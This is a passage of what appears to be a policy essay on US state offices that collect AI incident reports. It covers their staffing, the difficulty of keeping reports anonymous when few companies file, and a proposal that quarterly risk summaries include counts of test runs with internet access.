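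It is less clear that states have the staff to judge a technical explanation. Spangler reported that the first full-time hire at New York's office was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company. One contributor to the Carnegie report now works at Cal OES, but others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with states for the same people. Lehane argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. That is a reasonable objection to fifty states testing models, but recording incidents takes less expertise. States could share investigators for the few cases that need them.

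### Few companies and no rate

Pooling the states' reports would not make them more anonymous, because the same companies report to Illinois and California. If five companies file reports, a reader who knows nothing else has a one in five chance of guessing which one had a given incident, and a mention of the product or the month could identify it. Totals from the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS) hide individual companies only where enough of them report.

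The agencies could publish causes without dates or products, as in the hospital example, or ask developers for permission to name them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named themselves in the summer of 2026, so some developers might agree.

An incident form that asks about the amount of use would still collect no figures from developers that had no incidents. The summaries of internal risk that large developers normally file every three months would be a better place for these figures. The summaries could include the number of test runs in which a model could reach the internet, along with a statement that no incident occurred. The laws do not require either, but a developer needs the office's agreement to file on a different schedule in New York, and the office could ask for these figures in return.
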